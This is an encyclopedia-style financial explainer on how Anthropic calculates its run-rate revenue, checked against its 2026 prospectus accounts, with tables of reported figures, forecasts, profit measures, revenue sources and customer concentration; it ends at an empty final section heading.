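# Anthropic's run-rate revenue, 2023 to 2026

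## What run-rate revenue measures and how Anthropic calculates it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude language models and sells access to them. It was founded in 2021, made its first commercial sales in 2023 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and much of the rest comes from fixed-price subscriptions.

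Run-rate revenue is a company's sales over a short recent period, scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $10 million of services last month has a run rate of $120 million, regardless of what it sold in the previous eleven months. Recognized revenue is, broadly, what a company earned by delivering its service in a past period, as recorded under accounting rules. In the United States, those rules are the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP).

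Press reports usually call the run rate "annualized revenue" or "ARR". ARR stands for annual recurring revenue, a term that software companies mostly use for subscriptions under contract. That meaning fits Anthropic badly because, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. They put the contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned at about $10.8 billion as of June 2026, which is less than the company's revenue from April through June.

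A private company need not publish accounts and can choose which figures to release. If it is growing fast, its recognized revenue also goes out of date quickly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion for the whole of 2025 and $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone. In April 2026, an investor who had only the 2025 accounts would have put the company at about a quarter of its actual pace. A company also benefits from quoting its run rate because it is higher than recognized revenue while sales are rising.

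### The formula

Anthropic adds two parts together:

run-rate revenue = (consumption fees of the last 28 days × 13) + (one month's subscription fees × 12)

Consumption fees are charges that rise with use. Anthropic mostly charges them per token, a small unit of text used to measure a model's input and output. Much of this usage comes through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call Claude. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, or about a year. A 28-day period always contains exactly 20 weekdays, while a calendar month can contain 20 to 23. For a product used mainly at work, monthly totals would therefore vary even when demand was steady.

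As a hypothetical example, suppose a company took $100 million in consumption fees over the last 28 days and earns $50 million a month from subscriptions. Annualized, these come to $1.3 billion and $600 million, for a run rate of $1.9 billion. If a few customers run large one-off jobs in the next 28 days and consumption fees reach $130 million, the run rate rises by $390 million, or about 20%, to $2.29 billion, although the company has sold only $30 million more. If usage then falls back to $100 million, the run rate returns to $1.9 billion, and the one-off jobs have added $30 million to the year's recognized revenue.

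This may have happened to Anthropic on a large scale. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) cited an Axios item in which an unnamed AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to cap its employees' use of Claude. The story is second-hand. If it is true, and if all the spending fell inside one 28-day window, a single customer's mistake added $6.5 billion to Anthropic's run rate for as long as the window contained it.

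The two parts also differ in timing. Anthropic counts the subscriptions active on the day of the calculation, but it averages consumption over four weeks, so the consumption part reflects the pace of about two weeks earlier. When usage is growing by 10% a month, the consumption part is about 5% below the pace on that day. The formula can therefore understate the current pace of revenue as well as overstate it, although an unusually high month can cause a much larger overstatement.

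The Information published these details in March 2026 in *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth* (2026), citing a person with direct knowledge of Anthropic's finances. Parekh, in *AI: Diving into OpenAI vs Anthropic financial growth metrics*, reproduces the relevant passages, including the one about active subscriptions. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, used a nearly identical method, multiplying four weeks of total revenue by 13. In May 2026, Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews gave the same two-part formula for Anthropic, also from an unnamed source, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic confirmed the formula in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the prospectus, restates the definition in the same terms.

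Anthropic attached a string of warnings to the measure in the prospectus, which Ehsan (2026) sets out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*:

- The run rate does not replace GAAP revenue.
- It is not a forecast.
- Nobody independent has verified it.
- Holidays can move it. A window that takes in Christmas will carry a quiet fortnight's usage into the annual figure.
- It can include amounts from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies.

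Anthropic added that it expects growth in the run rate to slow, possibly sharply. The run rate on 31 October 2026 was $81 billion, but Anthropic would earn that much in a year only if sales stayed at October's level for twelve months. Its sales have changed in every quarter for which it has published accounts.

### Checking the run rate against the accounts

Until October 2026, outsiders had little to check the run rate against. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had sent a confidential draft of its registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, and it filed the public version, Form S-1, on 26 October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). That version had accounts only up to the end of June. On 2 November, Amendment No. 1 added the third quarter but left the October run rate blank, and Amendment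 No. 2 supplied it on 10 November.

The 2026 accounts in these filings are interim and unaudited, but they are much better evidence than what came before. In April, Albergotti (2026) warned in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* that leaked financial figures hardly ever match the ones companies report when they go public. In this case, the leaked figures were close. The Information, as quoted by Parekh, had put Anthropic's 2024 revenue at $381 million and reported a company projection of $4.5 billion for 2025. The prospectus figures are $386 million and $4.585 billion.

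The table gives recognized revenue by quarter, with each quarter multiplied by four for comparison with a run rate. The figures come from accounts of the filings in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Rijo, Ehsan and Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 were calculated by subtraction.

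| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Change on previous quarter | Quarter × 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | $0.197bn | | $0.8bn |
| Q1 2025 | $0.376bn | +91% | $1.5bn |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787bn | +109% | $3.1bn |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382bn | +76% | $5.5bn |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040bn | +48% | $8.2bn |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731bn | +132% | $18.9bn |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555bn | +144% | $46.2bn |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956bn | +47% | $67.8bn |

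Anthropic recognized revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

At the end of 2025 Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, nearly twice the $4.585 billion in revenue it booked for that year. The two figures are consistent because a year's recognized revenue is, in effect, the average of the run rate over the year, and Anthropic's run rate began 2025 at about $1 billion. If it had climbed to $9 billion in a straight line, the average would have been $5 billion. If it had grown by the same percentage every month, most of the rise would have come late in the year, and the average would have been (9 − 1) ÷ ln 9, or about $3.6 billion. The actual revenue lies between the two. Fourth-quarter revenue of $2.040 billion is also consistent with the year-end run rate. It corresponds to a yearly pace of $8.2 billion,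 centered on the middle of November, and a company growing that fast could easily reach $9 billion by the end of December.

The same reasoning applies to the more recent pair of figures. Revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, and the run rate on 31 October was about $81 billion, or 19% more. Ehsan attributes the difference to the different periods the figures cover, and the arithmetic supports this. The quarterly figure reflects the average pace of sales around mid-August, while the October figure is based mainly on sales from 4 to 31 October, whose midpoint is about two months later. Sales had to grow by a little over 9% a month between those midpoints to produce the difference, and they had grown by the equivalent of nearly 14% a month between the second and third quarters. The $81 billion is therefore compatible with the accounts, even if growth did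 not speed up.

It is harder to tell how steady the climb was. Ehsan estimates the run rate at about $71 billion on 30 September, which would mean a rise of 14% in October alone after a slow September. If that estimate is right, October was either the start of faster growth or a single strong month, which the formula multiplies by thirteen. The fourth-quarter accounts will help to show which it was, since sales at October's pace would bring in a little over $20 billion for the quarter.

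### Gross and net reporting of cloud sales

Many customers buy Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the platform keeps $20. Anthropic would book $100 of revenue and a $20 expense under gross reporting, or $80 of revenue and no expense under net reporting. It receives $80 either way, so the choice changes its reported revenue but not its profit.

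Anthropic reports revenue gross. Cape Fear Advisors found in the S-1 that the company counts the full sale as revenue and books the platforms' fees as an expense, as The Information had reported in March. Under accounting rules, the method depends on which party is the "principal", meaning the one that controls the service before the customer gets it, and which is an agent arranging the sale. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud companies as distributors. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can still reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

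OpenAI, by contrast, treats Microsoft as the principal in sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, because Microsoft controls the service and holds rights to OpenAI's technology. It therefore counts only the 20% that Microsoft passes on. A $100 sale through a cloud platform can appear as $100 of revenue at Anthropic and $20 at OpenAI. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* notes that OpenAI reports revenue before deducting that payment. Its total therefore combines net revenue from Azure sales with gross revenue from its own sales.

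The size of the distortion is in dispute. In April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's accounting overstated its $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion, Gizmodo reported. Removing that amount would have cut the figure by 27% and left Anthropic behind OpenAI. In September a source familiar with the company's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure by only 6% to 10%, leaving it roughly $19 billion to $21 billion ahead of OpenAI at that point. A large fall in the cloud platforms' share of sales over the summer could explain the difference between the two estimates, but there is no public evidence of one.

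Both sources may have had a stake in the answer. The lower estimate is still more plausible, partly because an earlier report used the $8 billion figure for a different quantity. Three days before Dresser's memo became news, Albergotti reported a discrepancy of up to $8 billion between the companies' methods. His figure was the amount OpenAI would add to its own run rate by reporting gross, which differs from the amount Anthropic would lose by reporting net. OpenAI gives up 80% of an Azure sale under its method, so switching would raise its total substantially, whereas Anthropic's total would fall only by the platforms' fees.

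A proper comparison will probably not be possible until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, which Forlini expects in 2027. The choice of method matters much less for tracking Anthropic alone. Anthropic counts cloud sales in full in both its run rate and its recognized revenue, and its growth would look different under net reporting only if the platforms' fees became a markedly larger or smaller share of its sales.

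## Reported figures and company forecasts, 2023 to 2026

Before its listing, Anthropic published its run rate only alongside other news. The first official figures came in September 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion funding round. More followed in 2026 with the $30 billion round announced on 12 February (Anthropic, 2026), the computing deal signed with Google and Broadcom in April, and the $65 billion round announced in late May. Willison argues that such figures deserve trust because lying to people who had just invested $65 billion would be securities fraud, and the prospectus would soon expose it. He notes that the writer Ed Zitron was very skeptical of the $30 billion run-rate figure for April. In the accounts, revenue from April through June averaged a yearly pace of $46 billion, which supports that figure.

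Figures for the periods between company announcements come from news reports, most of which quote unnamed people who knew the company's finances. Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic hits $3 billion in annualized revenue on business demand for AI* (2025) gives three figures for late 2024 and early 2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives the one for July 2025. Small's *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (2026) relays Bloomberg's figure for March 2026. Bloomberg was also the first to report the figure for the end of July. One person then confirmed it to Reuters, whose story Cyprus Mail (2026) carried.

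Sources disagree about the start of the series. Walker (2026), in *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026*, dates a run rate of $100 million to January 2023, while InterCapital puts it at roughly $87 million in January 2024. Walker's date cannot be right, because Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, stated in February 2026 that it had earned its first dollar less than three years earlier, and booked only $41 million in all of 2023. His series also rises just tenfold in the two years to January 2025, although he describes growth of more than tenfold a year. Moving his starting point to January 2024 resolves both problems.

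The Information reported in December 2023 that Anthropic had told some investors three months earlier that it was earning revenue at an annualized rate of $100 million. Epoch AI, a research group that collects such figures, dates this one to 3 October. Three months at that rate would account for $25 million of the year's $41 million in revenue, which is possible but leaves little for the spring and summer. The $100 million may have been generously rounded up.

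| Date | Run rate | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023 | $100m | Press report, unnamed people (The Information) |
| January 2024 | about $87m | Later compilation (InterCapital) |
| Start of 2025 | about $1bn | Company statement (Anthropic) |
| March 2025 | $1.4bn | Compilation of press reports (Epoch AI) |
| End of March 2025 | $2bn | Press report, unnamed person (Reuters) |
| End of May 2025 | $3bn | Press report, unnamed people (Reuters) |
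| July 2025 | $4bn | Press report (The Next Web) |
| August 2025 | over $5bn | Company statement (Anthropic) |
| October 2025 | about $7bn | Press report |
| End of 2025 | about $9bn | Company statement (Anthropic) |
| 12 February 2026 | $14bn | Company statement (Anthropic) |
| Early March 2026 | over $19bn | Press report, unnamed people (Small) |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30bn | Company statement (Anthropic) |
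| May 2026 | over $47bn | Company statement (Anthropic) |
| End of July 2026 | over $65bn | Press report, unnamed person (Cyprus Mail) |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71bn | Derived from the filing (Ehsan) |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81bn | Filing (Ehsan) |

### From tenfold growth to the slowdown of summer 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic said its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. By calendar year, it grew about elevenfold in 2024 and ninefold in 2025. The press figures for early 2025 were probably a little out of date when they appeared. Epoch AI lists $1.2 billion for 24 February 2025, but first-quarter revenue suggests a run rate of about $1.5 billion around mid-February.

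The run rate then grew faster, from about $9 billion at the end of December to over $47 billion in May. It more than doubled between 12 February and 6 April. By the end of July it had risen by about another $18 billion.

Growth was much slower in August and September. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October and the company's statement that $10 billion of this was added that month. This supports Ehsan's estimate of about $71 billion for 30 September. The run rate therefore rose by only about $6 billion, or 9%, in August and September combined, less than it rose in October alone. The quarterly accounts understate the slowdown because much of the 47% revenue growth between the second and third quarters came from growth before the end of July.

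A post in September 2026 cited the New York Times for an Anthropic run rate of more than $100 billion, but the actual run rate at the end of that month was some $30 billion below that. Investors expected "2026 revenue" of $100 billion to $120 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. The expected figure can only be the run rate at the end of the year, because Anthropic had booked $33.2 billion by the end of September and would need twice that in a single quarter to reach $100 billion.

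Part of the slowdown could be due to size, since it is harder for a large company to grow by a given percentage. But revenue growth also fell in dollars, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) mostly blames the products. He writes that OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, while users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus. He adds that Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention, which the company discusses in its prospectus.

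He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, without endorsing them. Holidays probably explain little of the slowdown. The run rate for 30 September is based mainly on usage from 3 to 30 September, when most people were back at work. It was only 9% above a July figure that covers a holiday month.

Anthropic gives lower prices as a third reason. It states in the filing that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that competition from cheaper rivals may have led to the cuts. With the same usage but no cuts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Growth in the previous quarter was 144%, so lower prices account for only a small part of the slowdown.

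Competition is therefore the most plausible main cause, although the case for it rests largely on one commentator's reading of the market. The October rise fits this explanation reasonably well, since customers who can leave with little notice can also come back quickly. Mowshowitz wrote on 28 October, before Anthropic had published the October figure, that growth was probably picking up again. However, a few very large jobs in October would also have produced the same figure.

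### Forecasts and results

The forecasts below are projections that Anthropic gave to investors and that reporters obtained. The Information reported most of them. Anthropic did not publish forecasts in its prospectus. "Revenue" means recognized revenue for the period.

| Forecast made | What it covered | Forecast | Case | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023 | Run rate, end of 2024 | $500m | Not stated | about $1bn |
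| December 2023 | Run rate, end of 2024 | over $850m | Not stated | about $1bn |
| Early 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | $2.2bn | Base | $4.585bn |
| Early 2025 | Revenue, 2027 | $12bn | Base | Open |
| Early 2025 | Revenue, 2027 | up to $34.5bn | Optimistic | Open |
| November 2025 | Revenue, 2026 | $15.2bn | Not stated | $33.2bn in nine months |
| November 2025 | Revenue, 2027 | $38.9bn | Not stated | Open |
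| November 2025 | Revenue, 2028 | $70bn | Probably optimistic | Open |
| December 2025 | Run rate, end of 2026 | $28bn | Conservative | $81bn on 31 October |
| December 2025 | Run rate, end of 2026 | $32bn | Not stated | $81bn on 31 October |
| January 2026 | Revenue, 2026 | up to $18bn | Probably optimistic | $33.2bn in nine months |
| January 2026 | Revenue, 2027 | $55bn | Probably optimistic | Open |
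| May 2026 | Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $10.9bn | Not stated | $11.555bn |
| By June 2026 | Run rate, end of July 2026 | over $50bn | Not stated | over $65bn |
| By August 2026 | Revenue, 2028 | $190bn to $200bn | Not stated | Open |

Every forecast in the table that has come due was too low, some by a wide margin. Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* reported a base case for 2025 that was less than half of the company's actual revenue that year. In mid-December 2025, Anthropic projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, with a conservative goal of $28 billion. The company had already beaten the conservative goal when The Information revealed those numbers in April, and it passed $32 billion by May. The January forecast of up to $18 billion for 2026 stood until July.

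One projection not in the table was slightly too high. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) described the company as on track for a run rate of nearly $10 billion at the end of that month, but it reached about $9 billion.

The forecast for 2028 has changed the most. In November 2025 it was $70 billion, according to The Information's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow*. The "probably optimistic" label is an inference from Fortune's wording that the figure "could reach" $70 billion. By August 2026 the projection was roughly $190 billion to $200 billion, nearly three times as much. Reuters reported, according to the Free Press Journal, that Anthropic's valuation in the listing depended on those forecasts. A company about to sell shares has an interest in a high forecast, and Anthropic's record of beating cautious forecasts for the next year or so is weak evidence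 that it will meet a bold one for two years ahead.

Reports have often confused run-rate revenue with revenue for the year. Fortune described the $70 billion as run rate, while The Information described it as revenue. TipRanks, the source of the November figures for 2026 and 2027, gave expected revenue for 2025 as nearly $7 billion. That is about the run rate in October 2025, and about 50% more than the revenue the company booked for the year.

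*Anthropic Hits $20B Revenue Run Rate but Needs to Triple by Year-End*, a web article summarizing a Reuters Breakingviews column, mistakes the $55 billion target for 2027 for a 2026 goal and concludes that Anthropic had nine months to nearly triple its sales. Muppidi's original report from January 2026, *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*, gives up to $18 billion for "this year" and $55 billion for "next year". Dey (2026), in *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports*, repeats both figures with the same years. Anthropic may still come close to $55 billion in 2026, because its sales will total about $53 billion if they only hold at October's pace for the rest of the year.

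### Break-even dates

Anthropic's forecasts of when it would stop losing money moved both earlier and later, and they used two different measures, cash flow and profit. A company is cash-flow positive when more cash comes in than goes out, whereas profit also counts costs that involve no payment in the period, such as pay in shares.

In early 2025 Anthropic's management expected the company to stop burning cash in 2027. It had burned $5.6 billion in 2024 and was projected to burn $3 billion in 2025. That summer Anthropic gave investors guidance that implied no full-year profit until at least 2028, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges*. In November 2025 it was still targeting positive cash flow in 2027, with free cash flow of $3 billion that year and $17 billion in 2028. Two months later it delayed the target to 2028 because the costs of training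 and running its models were growing faster than its sales, Muppidi reported.

Anthropic began generating cash much earlier. *Anthropic's Quarterly Revenue Jumps. The Company Says It's Now Cash-Flow Positive* (International Business Times, 2026) reported the company's announcement in October 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives operating cash flow of $6.6 billion for the first nine months of the year, compared with minus $2 billion a year earlier. This does not quite show that Anthropic met the November target early, because free cash flow is operating cash flow minus payments for equipment and buildings, and the $6.6 billion is the figure before those payments. The payments could become large, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure.

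### Operating profit and net loss

Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before financing items and tax. In May 2026 Anthropic projected operating income of $559 million for the second quarter and warned that it might not stay profitable. It earned $974 million that quarter, then lost $567 million in the third. The operating loss for the first half was $693 million, so Anthropic must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. Over the first nine months of the year it lost $1.26 billion, or about 4% of revenue.

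Operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between the second and third quarters, outpacing revenue. In the amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, Anthropic names two main causes:

- It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.
- It took $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

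Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had operating income of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. The $5.0 billion compute cost matters more for the future, though Anthropic needed the capacity and would have saved only the premium under longer contracts. Nolan reports that the company plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online. Until then, margins are under considerable pressure. By Sacra's figures, the ratio of revenue to compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third.

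Anthropic prefers a measure it calls adjusted operating income, which excludes donation charges and share-based pay. It was $2.463 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than in the second, but fell from 19% to 15% of revenue. Excluding a one-off donation charge is easy to defend, but share-based pay is a regular cost that existing shareholders bear. It seems to account for about $1 billion of the difference between the adjusted profit and the reported loss.

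The net losses are much larger, at $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, or $104 billion in nine months. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of that total to changes in the fair value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $100 on such terms and the shares then triple in value, the investor's claim is worth about $300, and the company has to record the extra $200 as a loss even though it has paid nobody anything. Anthropic's notes produced such large losses because investors raised their valuation of the company from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May.

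The operating loss accounts for another $1.3 billion of the $104 billion, and other non-operating items account for the remaining $8.5 billion or so. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, and once they become shares they will cause no more such charges. The conversion reduces existing shareholders' percentage of the company but does not use the company's cash.

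## Where the revenue comes from

Customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion, or 79%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended prospectus. Herrera and Kahn report usage-based revenue of $13.1 billion for the first half. The third-quarter figures below are the nine-month figures minus the first-half figures.

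| Period in 2026 | Consumption | Subscriptions | Subscription share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half | $13.1bn | $3.2bn | 20% |
| Third quarter | $13.2bn | $3.7bn | 22% |
| Nine months | $26.3bn | $6.9bn | 21% |

Subscription revenue grew slightly faster than usage revenue over the summer, but their shares of the total have barely changed. Roughly four-fifths of the run rate is therefore based on four weeks of usage fees.

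### Consumption, API and enterprise

Before the filing, press reports often put "enterprise" at about 80% of revenue, as Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* did. That is almost the same number as the consumption share, and it is easy to take the two for the same thing. Herrera and Kahn describe the whole $13.1 billion as coming from enterprise customers. But "consumption" refers to how a customer pays, "API" to how the customer reaches the model, and "enterprise" to who the customer is. Sacra's price list shows how they come apart:

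- A student who calls Claude from a hobby program pays per token. That is consumption revenue through the API, but the student is not an enterprise.
- A design studio with ten Team seats pays a fixed $20 to $25 a month for each standard seat. The customer is a business, but the revenue is subscription revenue.
- A bank on the Enterprise plan pays from $20 a month per seat, plus its employees' usage at API rates. It pays for consumption even if its staff only ever open Claude's own apps.

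Businesses could account for more than 79% of revenue, because they hold many of the subscriptions, or less, because some individuals pay per token.

### How agents raise spending

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A simple question to a chatbot may need only one call to the model, while a coding agent calls the model repeatedly as it reads files, edits them, runs tests and fixes what failed. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to include the relevant history of the task, and the input gets longer as the work goes on.

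Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A question of 2,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs 1.8 cents. If an agent makes 30 calls, with its input growing steadily from 5,000 to 35,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of output each time, it uses 600,000 input tokens ($2.40) and 30,000 output tokens ($0.60). The task costs $3.00, about 170 times as much as the question. If the agent needs 60 calls and its input keeps growing at the same rate, the task costs about $9.70, more than three times as much as with 30 calls. These amounts would be lower with caching, because Anthropic charges less for input cached from an earlier call.

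At $3.00 a task, a developer who hands over ten tasks on each of 20 working days spends $600 a month. Revenue can therefore rise steeply without new users. This example assumes heavy use, and Cordle, in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*, cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that agents multiply token use by 5 to 30. Most office work still costs much less than coding. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people who use Claude Enterprise for work other than coding spend an average of under $75 a month.

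Some customers balked at their bills. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) describes finance chiefs who got "a nasty surprise" from Claude Code, and notes that Uber had used up its 2026 budget within months. He is not surprised, since Uber would have set that budget in late 2025, before coding agents worked well. Cordle cites a report that Microsoft canceled most Claude Code licenses in one of its divisions by the end of June, partly to save money. In early June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned that reliance on business customers could become a weakness if they rebelled against AI costs. Cost-cutting may have contributed to the slowdown in growth, but Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the third quarter.

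Cordle goes further and argues that token pricing rewards waste, because customers pay for a model's padding and errors and then pay again to correct them. That is true of any single bill, but a wasteful model also gives customers a reason to leave, and Anthropic has been making tasks cheaper. Rijo quotes the prospectus as saying that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 has to run about 67% more tasks to spend the same amount.

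So far, usage has grown more than enough to make up for lower prices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) attributes a third-quarter reduction of about $600 million to discounts and the pricing of new models. That was a little over 3% of what revenue would otherwise have been. If Anthropic got the figure by applying old prices to actual usage, it overstates the loss, because customers would have used less at the old prices. But the figure covers only prices and discounts, so it leaves out any revenue lost when a model finishes the same task with fewer tokens.

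### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, as a research preview in February 2025 and launched it fully in mid-2025. It reached $1 billion in annualized revenue within six months of the full launch, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. The company's total run rate was about $7 billion in October 2025 and $9 billion at the end of December, so $1 billion from Claude Code was 11% to 14% of the total. By February 2026, Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion, Morningstar notes, or about 18% of the company's $14 billion total.

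Claude Code was growing faster than the rest of the company, but it accounted for less than a third of the growth between those dates. Coding as a whole probably accounted for more, because Claude Code revenue excludes the tokens Anthropic sells to other companies for use in their own coding tools.

Anthropic's split between consumption and subscription revenue does not show how large Claude Code has become, because the product earns both kinds. A programmer on a Max plan gets Claude Code as part of a subscription of $100 or $200 a month, while a company on the Enterprise plan pays for the tokens its engineers use to do the same work.

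The prospectus does not seem to report Claude Code's revenue separately. Sacra's summary of the accounts divides revenue only by how customers pay, and Rijo calls the 40% saving one of the few concrete product figures in the filing. If Claude Code had kept its February share of 18%, its run rate would have been about $14.5 billion at the end of October 2026, but its share could easily have changed after February.

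Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, as a preview in January 2026. Rijo quotes the company's claim that adoption "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". But non-coding users average under $75 a month, so Cowork needs many more users than Claude Code to bring in the same revenue.

### Dependence on large customers

In 2025 Anthropic relied heavily on two customers. Its June 2026 draft prospectus listed two unnamed customers that each provided 12% of 2025 revenue, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article on the leaked draft. That comes to about $550 million each. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Reuters and the Financial Times obtained the draft.

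The Information reported that Anthropic's two largest customers brought in about $1.2 billion when the run rate was around $4 billion, or 30% of the total. Some investors guessed that they were Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is consistent with what both companies were selling. GitHub had opened a Claude model to all Copilot users, and Cursor had said that its top subscription plan depended on multi-year partnerships with Anthropic and other model makers.

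By 2026 the revenue was less concentrated. No customer provided more than 10% of it in the first nine months, and the five largest together provided about 25%, or $8.3 billion. According to Sacra, customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, leaving 21% for the top five. If the same five companies are behind both figures, their share was about 29% in the first half. Their spending rose from an average of about $2.4 billion a quarter in that period to $3.6 billion in the third quarter, but other customers' spending rose faster.

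These figures do not capture Anthropic's dependence on the cloud platforms. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 50% of first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At least one of the three must account for well over 10% of sales, so Anthropic evidently counts the buyers who use the platforms, not the platforms themselves, as its customers. All three platforms sell competing models, and a customer who already buys through one of them can try a rival's model without finding a new supplier. If the same share applies to a $30 billion run rate, gross reporting could overstate it by $8 billion only if the platforms kept more than half of each sale.

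The customer base below the top five has widened quickly. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to 30 September 2026.

| Revenue from the customer, 12 months to 30 September 2026 | Number of customers |
| --- | --- |
| $10 million or more | about 250 |
| $1 million or more | more than 1,900 |
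| $100,000 or more | more than 11,900 |
| Less than $100,000 | about 40 million |

Each of the first three rows includes any rows above it. The 11,900 customers brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue for the twelve months, an average of $2.2 million each. Anthropic's count includes both companies and what Rijo calls "prosumers", individuals who use a product at a professional level. The 40 million smaller customers brought in the remaining 26%, or about $230 each, which is close to the $240 annual cost of Claude Pro, the cheapest individual plan, at the monthly rate.

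### Net revenue retention

Anthropic put its net revenue retention at about 900% on 30 September 2026. Net revenue retention is what a fixed group of customers spends now divided by what the same group spent a year earlier. A group that spent $10 million then and spends $90 million now has a retention of 900%. A figure above 100% means that increases in spending by some customers exceeded the revenue lost from those who cut back or left.

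Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was a little over twelve times that of a year earlier. If the 900% covers all customers and the same period, existing customers spent nine times as much as a year before and generated about 73% of the quarter's revenue, while customers who joined within the year generated the other 27%. Most of the growth would then have come from heavier use by existing customers, which is consistent with agents using many more tokens.

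Retention excludes new customers and does not show how many old ones left. If ten customers each spent $1 million, and nine left while the tenth's bill rose to $90 million, retention would still be 900%. The figure also depends on the starting date. In September 2025 many companies were only testing agents, so their spending had a lot of room to grow.

Retention cannot stay at about 900% for another year, because customers would have to spend about $150 billion in the third quarter of 2027, nine times what they spent in the same quarter of 2026. If the run rate grew for a full year at its pace of August and September 2026, it would rise by about 70%. Retention would then be below 170%, because part of that growth would come from new customers.

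### How durable the revenue is

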